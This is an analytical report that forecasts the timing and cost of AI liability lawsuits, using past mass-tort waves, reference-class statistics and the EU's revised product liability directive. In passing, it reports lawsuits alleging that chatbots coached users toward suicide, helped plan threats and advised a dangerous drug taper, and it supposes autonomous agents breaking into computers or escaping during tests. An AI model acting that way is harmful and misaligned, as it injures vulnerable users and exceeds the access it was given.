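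Bates and Mullin calculated that about 3,000 Americans a year developed mesothelioma around 2000 and that about 1,750 of them, or 58%, sued. If that share rose by ten percentage points while the number of illnesses stayed the same, another 300 people would sue each year. Bates and Mullin put the average value of a claim in 2006 at $1.1 million, so the extra claims would cost $330 million a year.

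The same division applies to AI. Researchers could roughly estimate the number of suicides among chatbot users, but they have much less evidence for estimating how many people would file claims for emotional dependence.

### The search for the next asbestos

Insurers lost so much on asbestos that they began looking for the next source of such losses. Four of the best-known candidates were mould, mobile phones, fast food and nanomaterials (substances made of extremely small particles or fibres).

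| Candidate | Reason for concern | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Brain cancer suits from 1992 | Courts excluded the plaintiffs' experts |
| Mould | $32 million Texas verdict, 2001 | Expensive home insurance claims, but no global settlement |
| Fast food | Obesity suit against McDonald's, 2002 | No jury trial, and bans in about half the states |
| Nanomaterials | Asbestos-like effects of some carbon fibres in mice, 2008 | No mass tort |

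Melinda Ballard, the homeowner who won the mould verdict, had accused her insurer of mishandling a water leak. An appeals court cut her award to about $4 million. Mould claims cost insurers a great deal for a few years, mostly under home insurance policies, until insurers excluded or limited mould cover. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine linked damp buildings to coughing and asthma symptoms, but it did not find enough evidence to link them to many of the more serious illnesses alleged in the lawsuits.

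None of the four has produced a large global settlement, while opioids, PFAS, Roundup and military earplugs have. Four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, though. If each candidate had a 25% chance of becoming a major wave, all four would fail 32% of the time (0.75⁴). At a 50% chance each, that falls to 6%. The record is therefore evidence against confident forecasts about these candidates, but an insurer could still have reasonably thought them worth watching.

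Insurers also have good reason to exclude risks that may never lead to a wave of lawsuits. An insurer loses some customers over a needless exclusion, but failing to exclude a risk like asbestos can bankrupt it. Exclusions can also prevent some lawsuits, because lawyers have less reason to sue a small business that has no insurance. The AI exclusions that insurers drafted in 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a large wave is coming.

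### Reference-class forecasting

The "next asbestos" lists relied on resemblance. Nanotubes are thin fibres, like asbestos, so people imagined a similar history. Reference-class forecasters instead start with a group of past cases, the reference class, and count how often each outcome occurred.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained the idea in a 1993 article, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. In the 1970s Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years.

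Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's first guess an inside view because it came from thinking about the plan. The expert's answer, an outside view, was more accurate because it included delays that nobody on the team could have listed in advance.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. A planner chooses a class of similar projects, finds the distribution of their results and adjusts the new estimate to match. For British rail projects, Flyvbjerg used a class of 46 earlier ones and found that a planner had to add 57% to the first estimate to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, that raised the estimate from £255 million to about £400 million.

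This procedure suits mass torts less well than railways. The table of lags for the eight famous waves is a poor reference class.

The list of eight past waves leaves out the failures. All eight ended in a large settlement because those are the waves people remember. Adding six failures (Bendectin, mobile phones, fast food, video games, silica and the cities' gun suits) would give eight successes in 14, or 57%. Even that figure is probably too high, since many suits fail before anyone calls them a wave.

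Unfinished waves cause a different error, which makes recent litigation look too fast. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as they were followed. Here the method covers six waves that began in 1999 or later, including five that settled and the talc litigation against Johnson & Johnson, which is still unresolved after 17 years.

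Two of the six settled in year five, which leaves four. One of those four settled in year six. The estimated chance that a wave is still unsettled after six years is therefore:

4/6 × 3/4 = 50%

Without talc, the result would be 40%. The AI cases and the individual social media claims do not affect the result, because neither group has reached its fifth year.

The waves also influenced one another. Lawyers carried money, precedents and experience from asbestos to tobacco and then to opioids, so the eight delays are not eight separate pieces of evidence. If the average correlation between them is ρ, they tell us as much about the average delay as this number of independent waves:

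n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With n = 8 and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is about 2.6. Nobody has measured ρ for mass torts, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

The hardest problem is choosing the class. The same record gives very different answers.

| Reference class | Number of waves | Median years from first suit to global settlement |
|---|---|---|
| All eight famous waves | 8 | 16.5 |
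| Without asbestos and tobacco | 6 | 10.5 |
| First suit in 1999 or later | 5 | 6 |
| One main company and one branded product | 4 | 5.5 |

A developer's lawyer could defend using the first row, and a plaintiff's lawyer could defend using the last. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. In the 1940s, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. The classes of mass torts that most resemble AI litigation are too small to have reliable statistics.

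### What a range of eight waves can tell us

A simple calculation shows the most we can learn from eight waves. It assumes that past and future waves are exchangeable, meaning that we have no reason to expect the next wave to be faster or slower than the others.

Line up the eight delays from shortest to longest. The ninth could fall below all of them, above all of them or into one of the seven gaps between them. If the waves are exchangeable, each of the nine positions is equally likely, and seven are inside the range. With n past waves, the chance of landing inside is:

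(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With n = 8 past waves, the next wave would have a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of taking between 5 and 44 years to reach a global settlement. It would have an 11% chance of taking less time and an 11% chance of taking more. A forecaster who wanted 95% confidence that the next wave would fall within the range of past ones would need 39 past waves.

We can test the formula on past waves by applying it as of the first suit in each later wave, using only the delays of famous waves that had already settled by then.

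| Wave | Year of first suit | Settled waves by then | Forecast range in years | Expected chance of success | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFAS | 1999 | 3 | 15–44 | 50% | 18 |
| Vioxx | 2001 | 3 | 15–44 | 50% | 6 |
| Opioids | 2001 | 3 | 15–44 | 50% | 20 |
| Roundup | 2015 | 4 | 6–44 | 60% | 5 |
| 3M earplugs | 2018 | 5 | 6–44 | 67% | 5 |

Two of the five forecasts would have succeeded, close to the 2.8 successes the formula predicts. But the forecast ranges were so wide that a success was of little use, and all three misses were waves that settled faster than forecast. Cut-off bias partly explains this pattern, since a slow wave that began in 2015 could not be in the table yet. Still, three misses in the same direction are a reason to suspect that the order of the waves matters.

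Settlements other than the famous eight would also have fallen outside the range. The fen-phen diet-drug litigation reached a global settlement in two years, and the copyright suit that authors brought against Anthropic settled in one.

### Whether AI belongs in the same class

Several features of AI litigation make a fast settlement more likely than the formula assumes. The families suing OpenAI started with experienced lawyers and chat logs, and states joined much sooner than they did against tobacco companies. Lawyers can also use AI to search documents and draft complaints, which lowers the cost of each claim.

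Other features could delay a settlement or prevent one. Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. Congress is considering bills that would displace some state laws. Developers could also settle individual cases privately before trial, as the social media companies did. A forecaster cannot add these effects together, because one appeals court ruling on speech could outweigh all the others.

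AI also changes much faster than the products in earlier waves. Asbestos insulation changed little for decades, so evidence from one trial was useful in the next. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so by the time a jury decides whether one version was defective, most users may have moved to a version with different faults.

AI litigation may not be a single wave, because suits over suicides, shootings, bad medical advice and hacking by autonomous agents involve different injuries and legal duties. The suicide cases resemble earlier product suits fairly closely, so past lags are some guide to their timing. There is no close precedent for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test.

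The formula is least useful for predicting the size of the largest losses. If waves were exchangeable, the next would have a one-in-nine chance of costing more than any of the eight before it, but the formula puts no limit on how much more. In all eight waves, people were injured one at a time, over years, and most of the companies survived or left a trust behind. A pandemic or a large cyberattack carried out with an AI system could injure millions of people within weeks, and the delays measured in past waves are no guide to when, or whether, anybody would pay for it.

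## A forecast for AI developers, worked through

A forecast of AI litigation is easy to excuse afterwards unless it names events with clear dates. Three events would show that lawsuits are pressing harder on the companies that develop chatbots:

- First verdict: a jury awards money for a physical or psychological injury blamed on a chatbot. It counts even if a judge later overturns it.
- First multistate settlement: a developer settles with at least five state attorneys general at once over harm to chatbot users.
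- First global settlement: a developer offers at least 100 injured people or families a deal meant to end nearly all private claims against it. The threshold rules out Character.AI's agreement in principle with a few families in January 2026.

Each estimate starts from two reference classes, the famous past waves and the social media litigation alone, and then adjusts for how AI cases differ.

### The first verdict

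The AI wave began with Garcia's suit in October 2024 and has already gone longer without a verdict than the Dalkon Shield wave, which took two years. The other seven famous waves took 3, 3, 4, 5, 16, 18 and 34 years to reach one. Their median of five years would put an AI verdict in October 2029, and their range would put it between October 2027 and October 2058.

The social media wave took 50 months, from January 2022 to the K.G.M. verdict in March 2026. Adding 50 months to October 2024 gives December 2028. One wave can't give us a range, so we use half to double the lag as a rough substitute, because four of the eight famous waves reached a verdict within half to double their median time. That gives a range from now until February 2033.

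One case can move much faster than a whole wave. The judge in Garcia's case had scheduled a trial for 25 months after she sued. The federal suit over the Soelberg deaths began in late December 2025 and was going ahead in April 2026, according to Daily Journal. On a similar schedule, it would reach a jury by about January 2028. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that Google now faces a suit from a North Carolina couple, who allege that Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter towards suicide. Because several companies are being sued in several courts, a delay in one case need not hold up the others.

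### The first multistate settlement

A coalition of 33 attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, and the company settled 34 months later, on August 26, 2026 (Bomey, 2026, *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety*). Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. If OpenAI settles after the same interval, it would do so in August 2029, or in April 2029 counting from Florida's suit in June 2026. An interval between half and twice as long, counted from October, would put the settlement between March 2028 and June 2032.

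Only three of the past waves included a settlement with many states. Tobacco took 54 months from the first state's suit, opioids took about seven years from the first of the new government suits, and the third wave took 34 months, so the median is 54 months. Counting from October 2026, the median puts a settlement with many states in April 2031, with a range from August 2029 to October 2033. By the range calculation used for past waves, there is only a 50% chance that the next case will fall within the range of the previous three.

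According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, the judge had mostly denied both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. Meta settled after 34 months, about a week after the trial began. A firm trial date, rather than the time elapsed, will therefore be the best sign of a coming settlement with OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel, so the settlement's timing could depend on the fastest court. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won its verdict 27 months later. An equally fast court would give one of the eight states a verdict against OpenAI in January 2029.

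### The first global settlement of private claims

The tobacco and opioid settlements paid governments, so they are poor evidence about private claims. In the other six famous waves, a global settlement took 5, 5, 6, 15, 18 and 20 years, a median of 10.5. Counting from October 2024, the median would put a global AI settlement in April 2035, with a range from October 2029 to October 2044. Adding Agent Orange, fen-phen, breast implants and the unfinished talc litigation does not change the median.

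No wave in either group took between 6 and 15 years, though, so the central date doesn't match any of them. A deal could come around 2030 if AI litigation resembles the faster waves, or could take until the 2040s if it resembles the slower ones.

Private claims against social media companies remain unsettled after 59 months, so they give only a lower limit on the time to settlement. The same wait for AI would last until September 2029.

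A company also needs to face a large group of claims before a global settlement makes sense. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed eight product liability suits against OpenAI as of November 7, 2025. The coordinated ChatGPT proceeding had 33 cases by December 1, 2026, so the number of suits against OpenAI doubled about every six months. If that continues, there will be roughly 500 by the end of 2028. If the proceeding instead keeps adding about two a month, there will be about 80, which OpenAI could settle one at a time.

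### Adjusting the dates

The two reference classes average 55 months to the first verdict, which gives May 2029 when counted from October 2024. They average 44 months to the multistate settlement, which gives June 2030 when counted from October 2026. Private claims have only one usable central date, April 2035. The next table shows how many months each difference between AI and past waves might add or remove. Nobody has measured these effects, so the numbers are judgments.

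| Difference | First verdict | Multistate settlement | Global settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs as evidence | −4 | 0 | −12 |
| Experienced lawyers | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Reusable rulings and complaints | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| Possible preemption | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| Appeals | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Disputed causation | +4 | 0 | +12 |
| Settlements just before trial | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−6** | **+6** |

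Plaintiffs can get chat logs quickly. In a suit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats against her, the judge's deadline for the man's logs fell eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Defendants can use the logs too. OpenAI argues that a full reading of Adam Raine's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Logs should therefore speed up the exchange of evidence more than they narrow the dispute over causation.

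That dispute could take up much of a trial. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in September 2026 the social media companies and two teenagers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI will look for similar explanations in the lives of the people suing it.

AEI, a free-market think tank, reports that many law firms are building practices around AI suicide lawsuits and advertising for clients. The adjustment for experienced lawyers is small because the social media plaintiffs also had them, and that wave's 50 months already include part of their effect.

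A ruling on a shared question can move several cases at once. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that Judge Kuhl's November 2025 decision on Section 230 sent three social media cases to bellwether trials. Settlements prevent such rulings. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, leaving later plaintiffs with only an early-stage ruling. Preemption and appeals matter most for a global settlement, because a developer that expects Congress or a higher court to end the claims has good reason to wait.

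The table below gives the estimates after these adjustments. The central date and the 80% range assume that the event eventually happens. The last three columns allow for the chance that it never does, which is about 15% for the first two events and 50% for the global settlement.

| Event | Central date | 80% range | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | May 2029 | 2028–2036 | 30% | 55% | 75% |
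| First multistate settlement | December 2029 | 2028–2035 | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| First global settlement | October 2035 | 2030–2046 | Under 5% | 10% | 25% |

The 50% is the share of 18 earlier waves that reached a global settlement of private claims. The nine that did were six of the famous eight, Agent Orange, fen-phen and breast implants. Tobacco, opioids, talc and the six failures did not. The verdict is more likely because AI plaintiffs have passed the stage at which judges dismissed the first fast-food complaint and the video game suits. The main risk to that forecast is that developers settle every strong case before a jury decides it.

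### How much developers might pay

One way to estimate the size of a settlement is to scale past ones to the company's revenue.

| Settlement | Sum | Annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck, Vioxx (2007) | $4.85 billion | $24.2 billion | 20% |
| Bayer, Roundup (2020) | Up to $10.9 billion | About $47 billion | 23% |
| 3M, earplugs (2023) | $6.01 billion | $32.7 billion | 18% |
| Meta, states (2026) | $12.19 billion firm, about $18 billion at most | $201 billion | 6–9% |

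OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. At Meta's share of revenue, 6–9%, a settlement with the states would cost OpenAI $0.8–1.2 billion. A private settlement at 18–23% of revenue would cost $2.3–3.0 billion. If OpenAI's revenue reached $100 billion, the state settlement would cost $6–9 billion and the private one $18–23 billion.

States may instead base their settlement demands on population. The eight that sued in October have about 24 million residents. OpenAI would owe them $1 billion at the $42 per person that Meta is paying, or about $450 million at TikTok's rate in Alabama. A deal covering the whole country at Meta's rate would cost roughly $14 billion, more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A reasonable central estimate for the first multistate settlement is $1.5 billion, with an 80% range from $100 million to $14 billion.

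The private figure is harder to defend. The Vioxx settlement averaged $100,000 a claim, and at that rate $2.6 billion would pay for 26,000 claims. Even at $1 million a claim, it would pay for 2,600. If OpenAI faces only 500 claims, settling them all at $1 million each would cost $500 million.

The smaller settlement could still affect decisions more today. Suppose a developer discounts future losses at 25% a year. A private settlement worth 20% of a year's revenue, with a 50% chance of happening and nine years away, counts for:

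0.20 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25⁹ ≈ 1.3% of a year's revenue

A settlement with the states worth 7.5% of revenue, with an 85% chance and three years away, counts for:

0.075 × 0.85 ÷ 1.25³ ≈ 3.3%

This assumes flat revenue. If revenue and settlements both grew by 25% a year, growth would cancel the discount and the private settlement would matter more.

Developers can also face large bills early. After only twelve months of litigation, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about 30% of its annualized revenue of roughly $5 billion at the time.

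### Lawsuits and model releases

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, in May 2024. It made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, 19 days before the Raines sued, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A verdict in May 2029 would come more than three years after that removal.

GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 three months after that, and GPT-5.2 a month later. If a developer releases a major model every six months, it will release about nine during the 55 months between a first suit and a first verdict, and five or six during a 34-month state case.

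An order to fix the model in dispute would then achieve little. The developer would still have to pay damages, and a verdict could change practices that carry over between models, such as checking users' ages, testing long conversations and deciding when a person should review a flagged account. Liability is therefore likely to affect how developers build and test models more than it changes any particular model.

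Replacing a model can also affect the evidence. Plaintiffs may need the old version to show how it responded to people in distress, so they have reason to ask the court early on to order the developer to keep it. In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Strict liability applies to products, so whether ChatGPT counts as one could decide whether jurors hear how OpenAI changed it.

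### Four kinds of harm

These estimates mostly describe suits over self-harm and delusion, because those suits are the furthest along. Other harms have different precedents. The probabilities in the table are rough judgments. The second column covers any jury verdict for a plaintiff, including verdicts in suits over money or property.

| Kind of harm | First verdict by end of 2030 | At least 1,000 private claimants by end of 2035 | Nearest precedent |
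|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and delusion | 40% | 30% | Social media |
| Bad medical or financial advice | 15% | 10% | Malpractice |
| Damage by autonomous agents | 10% | 25% | Data breaches |
| Rare catastrophe | No estimate | No estimate | None |

Most of the remaining chance of a first injury verdict by 2030 comes from the shooting cases. If courts accept claims for purely psychological harm, the social media wave, with its thousands of claims, will become a much closer precedent for AI cases involving self-harm and delusion.

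Medical advice cases may be easier to prove individually but harder to gather into a wave. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. A neurologist can compare that schedule with normal practice and estimate what would have happened on the full dose. The next patient will have a different illness and a different conversation, so the first verdict would be a poor guide to the value of the second claim. Financial advice claims are harder still, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over lost money alone, but the October state suits mention poor tax advice, so penalties are possible.

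If an autonomous agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may be able to afford its own lawyers and calculate its loss, in which case it would probably negotiate privately. But if the agent exposed personal data, thousands of people could have similar claims from one event. In September 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million people, and in July 2019, 22 months later, it agreed to pay at least $575 million. The famous waves all took far longer. A large settlement over an agent could therefore come before one over suicides, even though hardly anyone has yet sued over an agent.

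Past lags are almost no help in forecasting liability for a catastrophe. A developer's total worth would limit what victims could collect, and Congress might replace the lawsuits before they began. Within eleven days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, it passed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance and created a public fund, which eventually paid victims about $7 billion. A similar law after an AI disaster could compensate people quickly while removing much of the developer's liability, but nobody can estimate its terms from product litigation.

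### Other published forecasts

Published forecasts of AI liability are scarce and measure different things. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted more than 2,000 legal claims over "death by AI" by the end of 2026. The coordinated ChatGPT cases and the Tumbler Ridge suits total 70, and many of those plaintiffs are survivors. Gartner's category may include deaths linked to medical or vehicle systems, but for the prediction to be right, other sources would have to produce nearly thirty times as many claims. Even if the coordinated cases kept doubling about every six months, they would not reach 2,000 until early 2030.

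The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2024 that insurers could collect $4.7 billion a year worldwide in AI insurance premiums by 2032. If insurers paid out 60 cents of each premium dollar, claims would come to about $2.8 billion a year. That is close to the revenue-based estimate for one private settlement by OpenAI, but the total would cover many businesses that use AI as well as developers. The premium forecast also depends on how many companies buy insurance, so it can be right even if courts award very little.

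Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. At an average of $1 million each, those losses would total $10 billion. His scenario supports treating damage by AI agents separately from suicide claims, because slow growth in those claims is little evidence about the chance of thousands of simultaneous losses.

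### The EU directive

Outside the United States, the largest change is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised product liability law. It covers software, including software used over the internet. Under Recital 13, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. European plaintiffs will therefore avoid much of the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product.

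The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from December 9. Models released earlier generally stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. Because developers replace models quickly, most European users should be using models covered by the new directive within a year or two.

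An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the court can also presume either one once the plaintiff has shown that it is likely. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption. These rules could help families in suicide cases, though they would still need evidence that the chatbot probably contributed to the death.

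The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. According to EUbusiness, it also ensures that victims can claim against a business in the EU when the manufacturer is based elsewhere. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, so terms of service protect a developer less than they do in the United States.

The directive does not cover money lost through bad advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive also applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service, so it probably would not cover an agent that escapes during a developer's internal tests.

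The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Lawmakers are divided over a new proposal, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member, dismissing the argument that liability would hurt innovation.

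European claims may be easier to win than American ones but will probably pay less. Judges usually decide them without a jury, punitive damages are rare, and losing plaintiffs often have to pay some of the other side's costs. A 2020 EU law lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, which could make small claims worth bringing.

If a covered chatbot injures someone in mid-2027 and that person sues by the end of the year, a two-year case would produce a judgment at the end of 2029, seven months after the central date for the first American verdict. If the court hearing the case refers a question to the EU's Court of Justice, which typically takes about a year and a half to answer, the judgment would move to mid-2031. The answer would guide courts in all 27 member states, so a single European case could settle questions that American plaintiffs may have to argue state by state.
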